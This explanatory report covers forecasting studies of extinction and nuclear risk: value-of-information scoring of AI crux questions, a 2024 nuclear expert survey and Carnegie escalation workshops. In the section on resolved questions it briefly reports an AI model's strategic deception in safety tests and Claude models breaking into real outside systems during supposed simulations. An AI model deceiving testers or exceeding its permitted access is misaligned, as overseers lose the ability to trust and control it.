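The first route partly avoids the secrecy problem that IST and Metaculus faced, because it depends on what an official says. The third could resolve the question even if no AI were involved with nuclear weapons.

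This process produced 75 questions. To build a shared tree, the researchers took four that superforecasters had rated highly. These concerned AI locking large numbers of people out of money, voting or travel; cheap extinction-level pathogens becoming feasible; AI killing more than a million people without an adequate response; and developers shutting down an AI system that seeks power. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the chance of extinction if it came about. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. It rose to about 10.7 times that level if all four events happened and fell to 0.3 times that level if none did. The experts had less time and never rated the combinations, so the diagram of their views shows only the effect of each event separately.

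### How to measure what an answer is worth

Write U for extinction and c for the event in a shorter-term question. To measure how far an answer about c would shift a forecast of U, the report uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a forecast that moves from q to p, it is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information weights the shift after each answer by the chance of that answer:

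VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

This equals the improvement in log score on U that the forecaster expects from learning the answer. Someone who is already nearly certain about U can't expect much improvement, so the researchers divide by the most that any answer could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning U itself:

Maximum = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

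The report gives one superforecaster's numbers for the question about AI locking people out. This person put extinction at 0.1% and the lockout at 0.5%, but would raise extinction to 10% if the lockout happened. For the numbers to be consistent, the risk without a lockout must be about 0.05%. The shifts are then D(10%, 0.1%) = 0.367 and D(0.05%, 0.1%) = 0.00015, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

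The question's value is about 25% of the maximum for this forecaster, which is 0.0079. The table compares the question with two invented events for the same forecaster.

| Event | Chance | Extinction risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lockout, as published | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| An equally alarming event, 100 times rarer | 0.005% | 10% | 0.0995% | 0.2% |
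| A common event that doubles the risk | 40% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 4.2% |

The common event scores about 18 times as high as the very rare one, although it moves the forecast far less when it happens. The rare event almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster will learn next to nothing from that. The forecaster learns something from the common event either way, since the risk falls by two thirds if it doesn't happen. The published lockout scores so well, despite being unlikely, because half of the forecaster's total risk comes from scenarios in which it happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). In the interviews, experts often proposed dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% rule, and the question writers sometimes dropped conditions to make the events more likely.

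### The comparison with popular questions

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They ended up rating 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the platforms. For questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

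The table shows some of the scores as percentages of the maximum value. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and an "aligned" system pursues the goals its designers intended.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, inadequate response (2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
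| AI locks many people out of money, voting or travel (2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI in nuclear control systems (2030) | Interviews | 0.68% | Not asked |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (2040) | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
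| AI makes purchases autonomously (2030) | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Language model beats a chess grandmaster (2028) | Platform | 0.00% | Not asked |

The interviews probably produced better questions than selection by popularity did, at least for these judges, but the ninefold ratio is fragile. The forecaster in the worked example supplied most of the lockout question's 3.55%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the ratio would fall to about six. The popular questions also scored so close to zero that small changes in their ratings would change the ratio a lot. For 2050 to 2070, the question about a million deaths provides two thirds of the interview questions' total score, and its score also depends on one person's strong opinion.

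The comparison also favored the interview questions. Most of them had done well in an earlier round of ratings, and only two of the 13 were random picks from the lower half of the 75. One of those two, on autonomous purchasing, scored below most of the platform questions. The researchers picked for popularity when choosing the platform questions, which weren't written to be informative in this sense. A fairer test would use random samples from both sets, or the most informative questions from each.

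### Whose minds the questions would change

A question's value of information depends on what the judges believe. A forecaster who is wrong about how AI could cause a disaster will also be wrong about which warning signs matter. The experts thought the absence of aligned AGI would be the most informative outcome in the set, while the superforecasters gave it a fortieth of the experts' score. The experts also rated the platform question about human-level AI above nine of the 11 interview questions they saw, so the main result might have been quite different if they had been the judges.

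The superforecasters were not very consistent either. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their quick and careful ratings, made about two months apart, was 0.03. The person who valued the lockout question at 25% of the maximum had valued it at 1.8% in the quick round. All of them scored the revenue question at zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but the ratings were stable mainly for the top two questions.

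Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven forecasters who rated the combinations also roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These increases were larger than the group, on average, expected from a yes on any question except those about the lockout and the million deaths. If forecasters' estimates can change this much without any of the listed events occurring, their statements about what would change their minds are a rough guide at best.

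Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought a lockout would make extinction more likely, when such a warning might push governments to reduce the risk. FRI replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful response. The interviews did not require a causal link, so the ratings can't show whether the experts were considering the effects of a lockout or only treating it as evidence of the risk.

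Near-term questions may be limited in what they can settle. The experts rated the 2030 questions at an average of 0.63% of the maximum and the later ones at 5.9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a sister project that included the same eight superforecasters, measured how much closer an answer would bring sceptics and worried experts. The typical gap between the two groups was 22.7 percentage points, and they expected one of the best 2030 questions to narrow it by about 1.2 points.

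### What the platforms had missed

The researchers also sorted the questions by topic. AI harms made up 20% of the topic labels in the interview set and 7% in a set of 265 platform questions, while alignment made up 20% and 12% respectively. The platforms had relatively more questions about AI capabilities and investment (48% against 36%) and about society, politics and the economy (33% against 24%). One researcher compared 31 of the experts' alignment ideas with the platform questions and found only two that an existing question wholly or mostly covered. The biggest gaps concerned AI systems that seek power and AI developers' attitudes to safety. This comparison was one person's judgment, but it usefully complements the ratings because it doesn't depend on anybody's probability of extinction.

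FRI posted the ultimate question, four indicators and the matching conditional pairs in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), but the neglected questions did not become popular. At one count, the lockout question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters and stood at 7.9%. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction that...*, which covers events causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, had 136 forecasters. The researchers had suspected that their questions were too complicated to be fun.

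Complicated criteria can also drift away from the original idea. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which stood at 34% with only a handful of traders, objected that the title suggested an AI taking over a national government. The criteria are much milder. One way to meet them is for AI systems to cut off 1% of a country's population from their money for a year. The reference point given in the question is that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over suspected financial crime. One per cent of the British population is about 670,000 people, so an overzealous automated fraud check that took a year to correct could come close to meeting the criteria.

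The question about a million deaths changed when it moved to Metaculus. Superforecasters had given the original a 6% chance, which covered both the deaths and a poor policy response. The Metaculus version, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people...* (2024), covers only whether governments would respond inadequately, and it stood at 69% with 22 forecasters. Because it assumes the deaths occur, it leaves out their probability, which is most of what made the original informative.

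### Questions that have resolved or come close

The question about deceptive AI has probably met its criteria already. A public report by a leading AI company of "deceptive" behaviour by one of its most advanced systems is enough. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described strategic deception by an early version of the model in safety tests. The superforecasters had given this question a 32% chance and the experts 66%. On average, the superforecasters said a yes would multiply their estimated risk of extinction by 3.2, while the experts said 1.1. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying participants again as questions resolve from 2030, but they could check now whether participants' estimates have changed as predicted on this question.

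The conditions for the power-seeking question are about half met. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hacking on its own initiative. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic reported in October that it had then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which restricts the models without disabling them. The Metaculus question on whether an AI system will be shut down before 2050 for exhibiting power-seeking behaviour had 12 forecasters and stood at 70%.

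One clear official statement may be enough to resolve the nuclear question. The United States reportedly uses older kinds of AI for early warning, but that is not enough by itself, because the criteria require an official to say so, and someone would have to decide whether early warning is part of the "nuclear weapons control system". The revenue question depends on growth in every two-year period up to 2030. Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) was still open at 40%, with 29 forecasters.

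One of the 75 questions, which resolves at the end of 2026, is whether AI has begun to take over research and software work. The answer is yes if two of three conditions are met. One condition is that commercial apps written entirely by AI exist, which is almost certainly true by now. Another is that well-ranked journals have published three AI-written review articles. The last is a survey in which over 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say they could not do their current research without AI. Nobody appears to have run that survey, so the answer may depend on whether anyone can show that AI wrote three review articles without human help.

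## The survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, 2024

In 2024 FRI interviewed experts to look for cruxes about nuclear war, then put the questions to a panel several times larger than the one in its AI study. It worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the organisation PAX sapiens. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) announced the results that October, ahead of a side event at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The two organisations said that nobody had ever asked so many nuclear policy experts for forecasts. Tetlock's 1997 survey had 11 experts, and 79 contributed to the Lugar Survey's ten-year forecast of a nuclear attack.

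### Who took part

Williams and colleagues recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. They required five years' experience relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 finished the first survey. To broaden the range of views, the researchers asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree.

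Between March and May 2024, participants forecast the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and of events that might change it. Between June and August, they forecast the effects of policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Superforecasters spent 13 hours and experts spent 7.5. FRI paid participants an average of $525 each.

None of the 110 experts lived in Russia, China, Israel or Iran. Five were originally from Russia and one from China, compared with 28 from the United States and 17 from Pakistan. The survey was available only in English, and most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, with few in government. The panel therefore had very little input from people who live under the Russian or Chinese governments, or have worked for them, when estimating what those countries' leaders might do.

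### The main forecasts

The main question was whether, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The table lists the answers, along with the yearly risk, calculated as if it were constant.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Yearly risk implied by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% |
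| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

The public sample consisted of participants in earlier FRI studies. FRI had recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and similar topics, so they do not represent the general population.

The experts' forecasts differed from each other more than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Two gave zero, so using the geometric mean of odds would have made the panel's combined estimate zero.

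A comparison with FRI's 2022 tournament suggests that the superforecasters' figure is less precise than it looks. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050, which is about 0.06% a year. Two years later the median superforecaster gave 0.05% a year to a disaster with a threshold of only 10 million deaths. Every war that meets the 2022 definition also meets the 2024 one, so the later figure should be higher, probably much higher. The two panels may have had different members, but forecasters may also adjust probabilities this low very little for the size of the disaster in the question.

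### Reasons for high and low forecasts

People with high forecasts pointed to the war in Ukraine, tension over Taiwan, the collapse of arms control treaties, the spread of nuclear weapons, and new technology that leaves leaders less time to decide. People with low forecasts cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and argued that deterrence works because most leaders are rational enough to avoid their own destruction. They also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities, and that a strike with one or a few small weapons is more likely.

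Both sides could find support in the record of near misses, because the term has no agreed definition. Williams and colleagues gave participants six lists of near misses. The longest lists average about one every two years. The shortest, by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, has only three cases since 1945 in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or one every 24 years.

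In some of the written explanations, the forecast is only weakly tied to the reasoning. One expert estimated that there is a close call every year, assumed that one of them would lead to a catastrophe over the period, and concluded that "1 in ~20 years is 5%". But that 5% is a yearly risk, which adds up to 64% over twenty years. Another participant began at 0.1%, then read comparisons supplied by the researchers and moved to 0.46%, the chance of rolling three sixes in a row. The forecast rose almost fivefold although nothing about nuclear weapons had changed. A third estimated the danger from leaders' mental health by assuming 38 new leaders of nuclear states over twenty years, a 4% chance that each is depressed, and a 1% chance that depression leads to a launch. This gives 1.5%, about half of that person's total.

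Different views on nuclear strategy do not seem to explain the gap between the two groups. The researchers asked everyone to choose between opposing statements on deterrence, escalation, disarmament and nuclear energy, and the experts and superforecasters chose in similar proportions. Experts who thought deterrence was fragile gave somewhat higher forecasts than those who thought it robust, while superforecasters who thought it fragile gave lower ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference to the forecast either.

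### Events that would change the forecasts

To find cruxes, the researchers interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy and turned their answers into questions about events before 2030. Every participant answered questions on 14 general topics and on one of four rivalries, which they chose. Most also received a second rivalry at random. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, and how likely a catastrophe by 2045 would be if it happened and if it did not.

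The table shows the median probabilities and relative risks. A relative risk of 2x means the event would double the forecast probability of catastrophe. The conflicts count only if they kill more than 500 people in a calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: relative risk | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation (not a test) | 1% | 4x | 0.5% | 6.7x |
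| Russia–US conflict | 5% | 3.1x | 1.8% | 2.8x |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3x | 5.5% | 1.9x |
| Detonation after a false alarm | 1.3% | 3x | 0.1% | 3x |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3x | 19% | 1.9x |
| Non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | 2x | 0.3% | 1.8x |
| China–US conflict | 10% | 1.8x | 6% | 2x |
| North Korea–US conflict | 4% | 1.7x | 2% | 2x |
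| Conflict between the two Koreas | 8% | 1.6x | 3.3% | 1.4x |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5x | 30% | 1.2x |
| India–Pakistan conflict | 20% | 1.4x | 6.5% | 1x |
| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 1.3x | 5% | 1.2x |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | 1x | 0.05% | 1x |

Even a deliberate nuclear attack would raise the median expert's forecast only to about 20%, although 56% of the experts thought any deliberate use was highly likely to escalate until several weapons had been fired. These views are compatible because several small weapons aimed at military targets could kill far fewer than 10 million people. Scoblic and Samotsvety's disagreement over London was about this same step from first use to attacks on cities.

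The experts' forecast for India and Pakistan was closer to the historical rate than the superforecasters' was. Between 1989 and 2020, fighting between the two countries killed more than 500 people in only one year, 1999, during the Kargil War. At that rate, the chance of at least one such year in six is about 17%, near the experts' 20% and well above the superforecasters' 6.5%. The superforecasters may have had good reasons for forecasting so far below the base rate.

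Many of the other events left the median forecast unchanged. They include summits between rivals, a North Korean nuclear test, a terrorist attack in India that the government blames on Pakistan, the United States adopting a no-first-use policy or rejoining the Iran nuclear deal, and missile submarines becoming easier to find. Some participants would still change their forecasts, but they often disagreed about the direction, so the increases partly offset the decreases.

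After an accidental nuclear detonation, about half the experts would raise their forecast, mostly because other governments might mistake the explosion for an attack. Roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to improve safety. Others pointed out that armies store their weapons far from cities and that leaders could use a hotline to explain. About 60% of superforecasters would raise their forecast, but by so little that the median multiplier rounds to 1x.

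### How much of the risk runs through Taiwan

Probability and relative risk have to be read together. Russia–US conflict has the higher relative risk, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is five times as likely in the experts' view. Start with the experts' overall 5%. If China invades, the risk is 2.3 × 5% = 11.5%, so the part of the risk that lies in futures with an invasion is

0.25 × 11.5% ≈ 2.9 percentage points

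That is more than half of the total. The remaining 2.1 points lie in the 75% of futures with no invasion, where the risk is about 2.8%. For conflict between Russia and the United States, the risk rises to 3.1 × 5% = 15.5%, and

0.05 × 15.5% ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The 2.9 points include any catastrophe in the futures with an invasion, even one in Kashmir that has nothing to do with Taiwan, so they are not all due to the invasion. An event with a 25% chance would "account for" a quarter of the risk even if it made no difference to that risk. The amount above that baseline is 0.25 × (11.5% − 5%), or about 1.6 points.

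The shares cannot be added together either, because the paths overlap. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could easily lead to a China–US conflict with more than 500 deaths, and a nuclear war that followed would be counted under both. The same calculation for the table's seven conflicts, including Taiwan, and for Iran's acquisition of nuclear weapons gives shares that add up to about 206% of the total risk.

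The calculations also mix medians from different sets of experts. Only 36 experts gave usable relative risks for Taiwan, while the 5% comes from all 110. The resulting error can be large, as the policy results show. The median expert thought a full ban on nuclear tests would cut the risk by 10%, which would take 0.5 percentage points off a 5% risk. But Williams and colleagues also calculated each expert's reduction in percentage points before taking the median, and got 0.05 points, a tenth as much.

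The detonation questions raise the same problem. Nuclear weapons cannot kill 10 million people before 2030 unless at least one detonates by then. The experts' medians for deliberate, mistaken and accidental detonations imply that only about 0.45 percentage points of the 5% risk through 2045 lie in futures with a detonation before 2030. If the 5% were spread evenly over the years to 2045, about 1.4 points would fall before 2030. The experts may have expected most of the danger to come later, but it is at least as likely that their medians are inconsistent. The figures calculated for Taiwan and Russia are best read as a rough ranking.

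### Evidence of danger and causes of danger

The relative risks in the first survey combine what an event would cause with what it would reveal. One participant who would raise their forecast after an accidental detonation explained that if weapons were going off by accident, they would worry more about weapons going off for any reason. This participant saw the accident mainly as a sign of poor safety. Others were thinking of the accident's effects, because they feared that another government would retaliate by mistake.

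A simple example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose relations between two nuclear powers have a 20% chance of being bad, and that the risk of catastrophe is 17% if they are bad and 2% if they are good. The overall risk is 5%. The two governments sign an arms treaty with a probability of 5% if relations are bad and 40% if they are good, and the treaty itself changes nothing. Someone who learns of the signing should still lower their forecast:

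(0.2 × 0.05 × 17% + 0.8 × 0.40 × 2%) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 2.5%

The treaty has a relative risk of about 0.5x, but it does not itself lower the risk. A diplomat who took the ratio as a measure of the treaty's effect could spend years negotiating it without reducing the risk.

The crux forecasts are still useful for warning, because an analyst wants to know which events should cause alarm, whether or not those events cause the danger. A government choosing policies needs to know their causal effect alone, which is why respondents to the second survey estimated only that.

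The effects of some policies are hard to separate from the effects of the better relations that would make them possible. It is difficult to picture North Korea joining a crisis network with the United States, for example, unless relations between them improved. Some of the reported reductions in risk probably still include the effect of better relations.

### The six general policies

Everyone who took the second survey assessed the same six policies:

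- **Crisis communications network.** All nuclear-armed states join a secure, encrypted network that lets leaders speak to each other directly, in pairs or in groups. The researchers' example was CATALINK, a proposal that IST promotes.
- **Failsafe reviews.** Each nuclear-armed state examines its own forces for ways that a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead to a launch, and plans how to prevent it.
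- **AI risk framework and moratorium.** The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers agree on how to assess AI in NC3 and stop using the most dangerous kinds.
- **Test ban.** All nuclear-armed states sign and ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
- **Fissile material cut-off.** The five recognised powers, India and Pakistan agree to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons.
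- **End of sole authority.** A US president would need the approval of the vice president and the speaker of the House to launch nuclear weapons.

The next table gives the median relative risk for each policy, where 0.8x means a 20% cut in risk. It also gives the chance of adoption, with and without $500 million for a non-profit group working to get the policy adopted.

| Policy | Experts: relative risk | Experts: adoption, then with funding | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: adoption, then with funding |
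|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 0.75x | 15%, 25% | 0.85x | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.8x | 15%, 30% | 0.9x | 7%, 10% |
| AI framework and moratorium | 0.8x | 20%, 30% | 0.93x | 9%, 12% |
| Test ban | 0.9x | 6.5%, 10% | 0.95x | 5%, 7% |
| End of sole authority | 0.9x | 10%, 20% | 0.97x | 4%, 5% |
| Fissile material cut-off | 0.91x | 5%, 6.5% | 0.97x | 5%, 9% |
| All six together | 0.5x | Not asked | 0.58x | Not asked |

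Under the AI policy, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom would first write a joint framework for judging the risks of putting an AI model into NC3. The framework would cover features of the model, such as its transparency, error rate, alignment and vulnerability to cyberattack, and features of the task, such as its importance and how much the system does without a human. The five governments would use the framework to decide which uses are high-risk, then declare a moratorium on those uses only. They would also begin talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against each other's systems.

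Participants estimated the moratorium's effect on the assumption that all this would be in place by January 2027. The deadline for estimating its chance of adoption was three years later. The experts gave it a 20% chance, the highest of the six proposals, and 78% of them thought it would reduce the risk. Part of its appeal may be that the five governments themselves would decide what counts as high-risk, which makes agreement easier but could leave the moratorium restricting almost nothing. The secrecy that made the 2022 forecasts on NC3 hard to score would also make a moratorium hard to verify.

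The crisis network was the most popular policy in both groups. Supporters cited the Cuban missile crisis, when slow communication made a dangerous situation worse. Sceptics replied that governments have left existing hotlines unanswered, and that a leader could use the network to mislead. The main objections to failsafe reviews were that they mostly address accidents, which some participants considered a small part of the danger, and that nuclear-armed states already review their own systems.

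Ending sole authority was the most divisive policy. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because the United States would respond more slowly in a crisis and its threats would be less credible.

The experts expected the policies to overlap. Multiplying their six relative risks gives 0.35x, but they estimated 0.5x for the whole package. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.64x, and they estimated 0.58x for the package, so they apparently expected the policies to reinforce each other slightly.

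The two groups' disagreements compound when their estimates are combined to judge whether to spend $500 million on a crisis network. The experts' medians put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, and suggest that the network would cut that risk by a quarter and that the money would raise the chance of getting the network by 10 percentage points. Together, these estimates give the money about a 1 in 800 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians give about 1 in 8,000. Williams and colleagues warn against using the results to calculate cost-effectiveness, because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people and the largest wars probably account for most of the expected deaths.

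Smaller groups assessed 17 policies for particular rivalries. The ten experts on China and the United States thought that regular high-level nuclear talks would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of happening. This was the best combination of effect and likelihood among the policies discussed here, but the estimates deserve little weight because they come from only ten people.

The abstract for a Harvard seminar, Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, describes an article version of the study but names no journal. The abstract gives the same medians of 5% and 1% and highlights the finding that two widely discussed ideas, no first use and ending sole authority, seemed relatively unimportant. The evidence on no first use is thin because most participants considered it only as an event that might change their forecast, and only the small group answering on China was asked about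 it as a US policy.

### Incoherent answers

The overall risk must lie between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it does not. Someone who gives 5% overall cannot consistently give 8% if China invades Taiwan and 6% if it does not. The researchers removed answers like this unless they could correct an obvious slip, such as a missing decimal point. They also removed answers that contradicted the participant's written explanation. They removed at least one forecast from one third of participants.

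Williams and colleagues report dropping fewer than 5% of all the forecasts they analysed, but they dropped a much larger share of the relative risks. They excluded all the relative risks of anyone who gave three or more faulty answers of this kind, which affected 19 of the 110 experts but only two of the 41 superforecasters. The experts' relative risks for the general events therefore come from 87 to 89 people. The difference shows that the superforecasters handle conditional probabilities better, but it does not show which group is right about Russia.

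The check catches answers that point in the wrong direction but misses some that are too large. A participant could give an event a 25% chance and estimate the risk at 5% overall and 30% if the event happens. The event alone would then contribute 7.5 percentage points, more than the total, but the answer would pass as long as the participant put the risk without the event below 5%.

Another cleaning rule affects the policy results. The researchers treated some answers as probable mistakes unless the participant's explanation supported them, including any forecast that the crisis network, failsafe reviews, AI policy, test ban or fissile material cut-off would increase the risk. The published results show no such forecasts for these five policies. They show some only for the end of sole authority, which the rule did not cover. The zeros may be accurate, but the rule makes them weaker evidence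 that no participant expected an increase.

The rule also favours one side of the old debate over no-first-use pledges. Some strategists believe these pledges weaken deterrence and so make war more likely. Participants who held this view had to explain it, whereas those who thought the pledges would reduce the risk did not. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of policies may have favoured cutting nuclear forces over strengthening them. Only two of the 23 policies involved a larger role for any nuclear weapon. At the start, 40% of the experts agreed that governments should push for complete disarmament now, and 19% agreed that disarmament would be undesirable even if possible.

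### Early tests of accuracy

The researchers also used reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how well they predicted the median expert's answers. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on questions about catastrophe, while experts were more accurate on questions about events before 2030.

The scores do not help much in deciding whose forecasts to trust. Among the experts, the third who best predicted the group's 5% forecast had a median forecast of 2%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 25% for the worst third. As in the 2022 tournament, people with typical views may have had an advantage, since 2% is closest to 5% and 25% is furthest away. On the questions about earlier events, the pattern reversed, and the better predictors generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

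Real outcomes offer a better test, and the first survey had five questions that resolve in 2026:

- the number of nuclear warheads in the world, in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 count;
- the number held by each country in the participant's chosen rivalry;
- deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war during 2025;
- deaths during 2025 in other conflicts involving nuclear-armed states;
- the number of UN members that had signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 1 January 2026.

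Three of these quantities change slowly. The world's stock of warheads changes by only a per cent or two a year, although China's is growing fast, and only a handful of states joined the prohibition treaty after the survey. Forecasting no change would have worked well for these three, as it did in the 2022 tournament. The questions on deaths were harder. The war in Ukraine continued throughout 2025. Israel is on the researchers' list of nuclear-armed states, so the war in Gaza probably accounted for many of the deaths in other conflicts. Accuracy on any of the five questions would be only weak evidence of the accuracy of a participant's 2045 forecast.

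More questions resolve in 2030, and some of them have faulty criteria. If a nuclear weapon explodes and nobody admits responsibility, the rules count it as both an accident and a deliberate attack. Any nuclear explosion that the international monitoring network reports can meet the criteria for a non-state group acquiring a weapon, so a North Korean test would technically count. One question asks whether the Russia–Ukraine war will cause fewer than 500 deaths in 2029, but under its criteria it resolves yes if more than 500 people die in a conflict between the United States and Russia. Participants presumably answered the questions as the researchers meant them, and the researchers will have to resolve them the same way.

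### Events since the survey

The largest change since 2024 is the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

In the second survey, 25 experts had considered a replacement. Their median was a 20% cut in the risk, with a 20% chance of adoption by 2030. Since they already thought a replacement unlikely, the expiry should not change their forecasts much. Suppose it became certain that there would be no new treaty. If a treaty would have brought the risk down from 5% to 4%, the risk without one is

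(5% − 0.20 × 4%) / 0.80 = 5.25%

This assumes that the treaty's absence should change a forecast only through the loss of the treaty's own effect. A forecaster who also takes the expiry as a sign of worse relations might raise their forecast further.

The death thresholds in two of the survey's questions were too high to capture the 2025 clash between India and Pakistan, the most serious between them in years. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. The attack fell short of the 30 deaths that the terrorism question requires, but it led to four days of fighting between the two nuclear-armed states in May. Reported deaths in that fighting were well below the 500 needed to count as a conflict.

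Another question probably resolved as yes when Presidents Trump and Putin met in Alaska in August 2025. The median participant had said that such a meeting would not change the forecast, and the treaty expired six months later.

One of the questions about AI is whether every state that admits to having nuclear weapons will declare by 2030 that humans will keep control of launches. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in 2022, and President Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 probably adds China. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea would still have to make similar statements.

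## The Carnegie workshops on escalation between nuclear-armed states, 2024

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, ran three workshops on how likely a particular crisis is to turn nuclear and how far a nuclear war would then spread. A government in the middle of a crisis needs these forecasts, which are narrower than those Williams and colleagues collected. Their medians, 5% from experts and 1% from superforecasters, were for a nuclear catastrophe anywhere in the world over two decades.

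James Acton, one of the organisers, told Scoblic in 2022 that he couldn't estimate even the order of magnitude of the chance of nuclear use. A year later, in an essay for Metaculus, Acton still thought such forecasts were extremely difficult but had changed his mind about their value. US policy on Ukraine already depended on officials' unstated guesses about escalation. Someone who puts the chance of Russian nuclear use at 0.01% if Ukraine tries to retake Crimea can reasonably support arming the attempt, while someone who puts it at 10% has good reason to hesitate. Acton recommended forecasting specific scenarios, because the main danger can change quickly. Before the invasion he thought it was direct NATO intervention, and by 2023 he thought it was a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. For the same reason, he doubted the value of estimating the chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange over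 fifty years.

### Twelve imagined crises

Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and Acton held a workshop on North Korea in Washington, one on Russia in London and one on China at Stanford. Each lasted a day and had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear and country specialists, expert forecasters, and a few psychologists and scientists. Of the 36 people who took part, one attended two workshops and another all three, so there are 39 sets of answers. The organisers looked for specialists who disagreed about the likelihood of escalation. Some participants had held senior government or military posts, but none was serving at the time.

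Before each workshop, participants received four one-page scenarios set in 2029 and notes on the forces and policies of the countries involved. Each scenario ends with 25 people dead, but the scenarios differ in who died, who attacked first and whether anyone intended the deaths. In one of the China scenarios, a Chinese missile brings down a Japanese airliner during an allied air exercise. In one of the Russia scenarios, Putin dies suddenly and a general challenges his successor.

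One of the North Korea scenarios, adapted from a book by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, begins with three US B-2 bombers flying close to the North Korean border. Two days later, a private jet carrying a mother and two young children leaves South Korea for Mongolia. The cockpit loses power, the pilot misses a turn, and the jet ends up on almost the same path as the bombers. North Korea shoots it down, killing all six people on board, and announces that it has destroyed an American bomber. South Korea's president orders missile strikes on North Korea's air force headquarters and a Kim family palace, with only a few minutes' notice to the United States. The strikes kill 19 people.

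According to the notes for that workshop, North Korea plans to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack threatens Kim Jong Un's command of his forces. The notes leave out which party holds power in Washington, so participants had to allow for that kind of uncertainty in their estimates.

### The six thresholds

The researchers divided each crisis into six thresholds, where "adversary" means North Korea, Russia or China.

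| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The starting crisis, with 25 dead |
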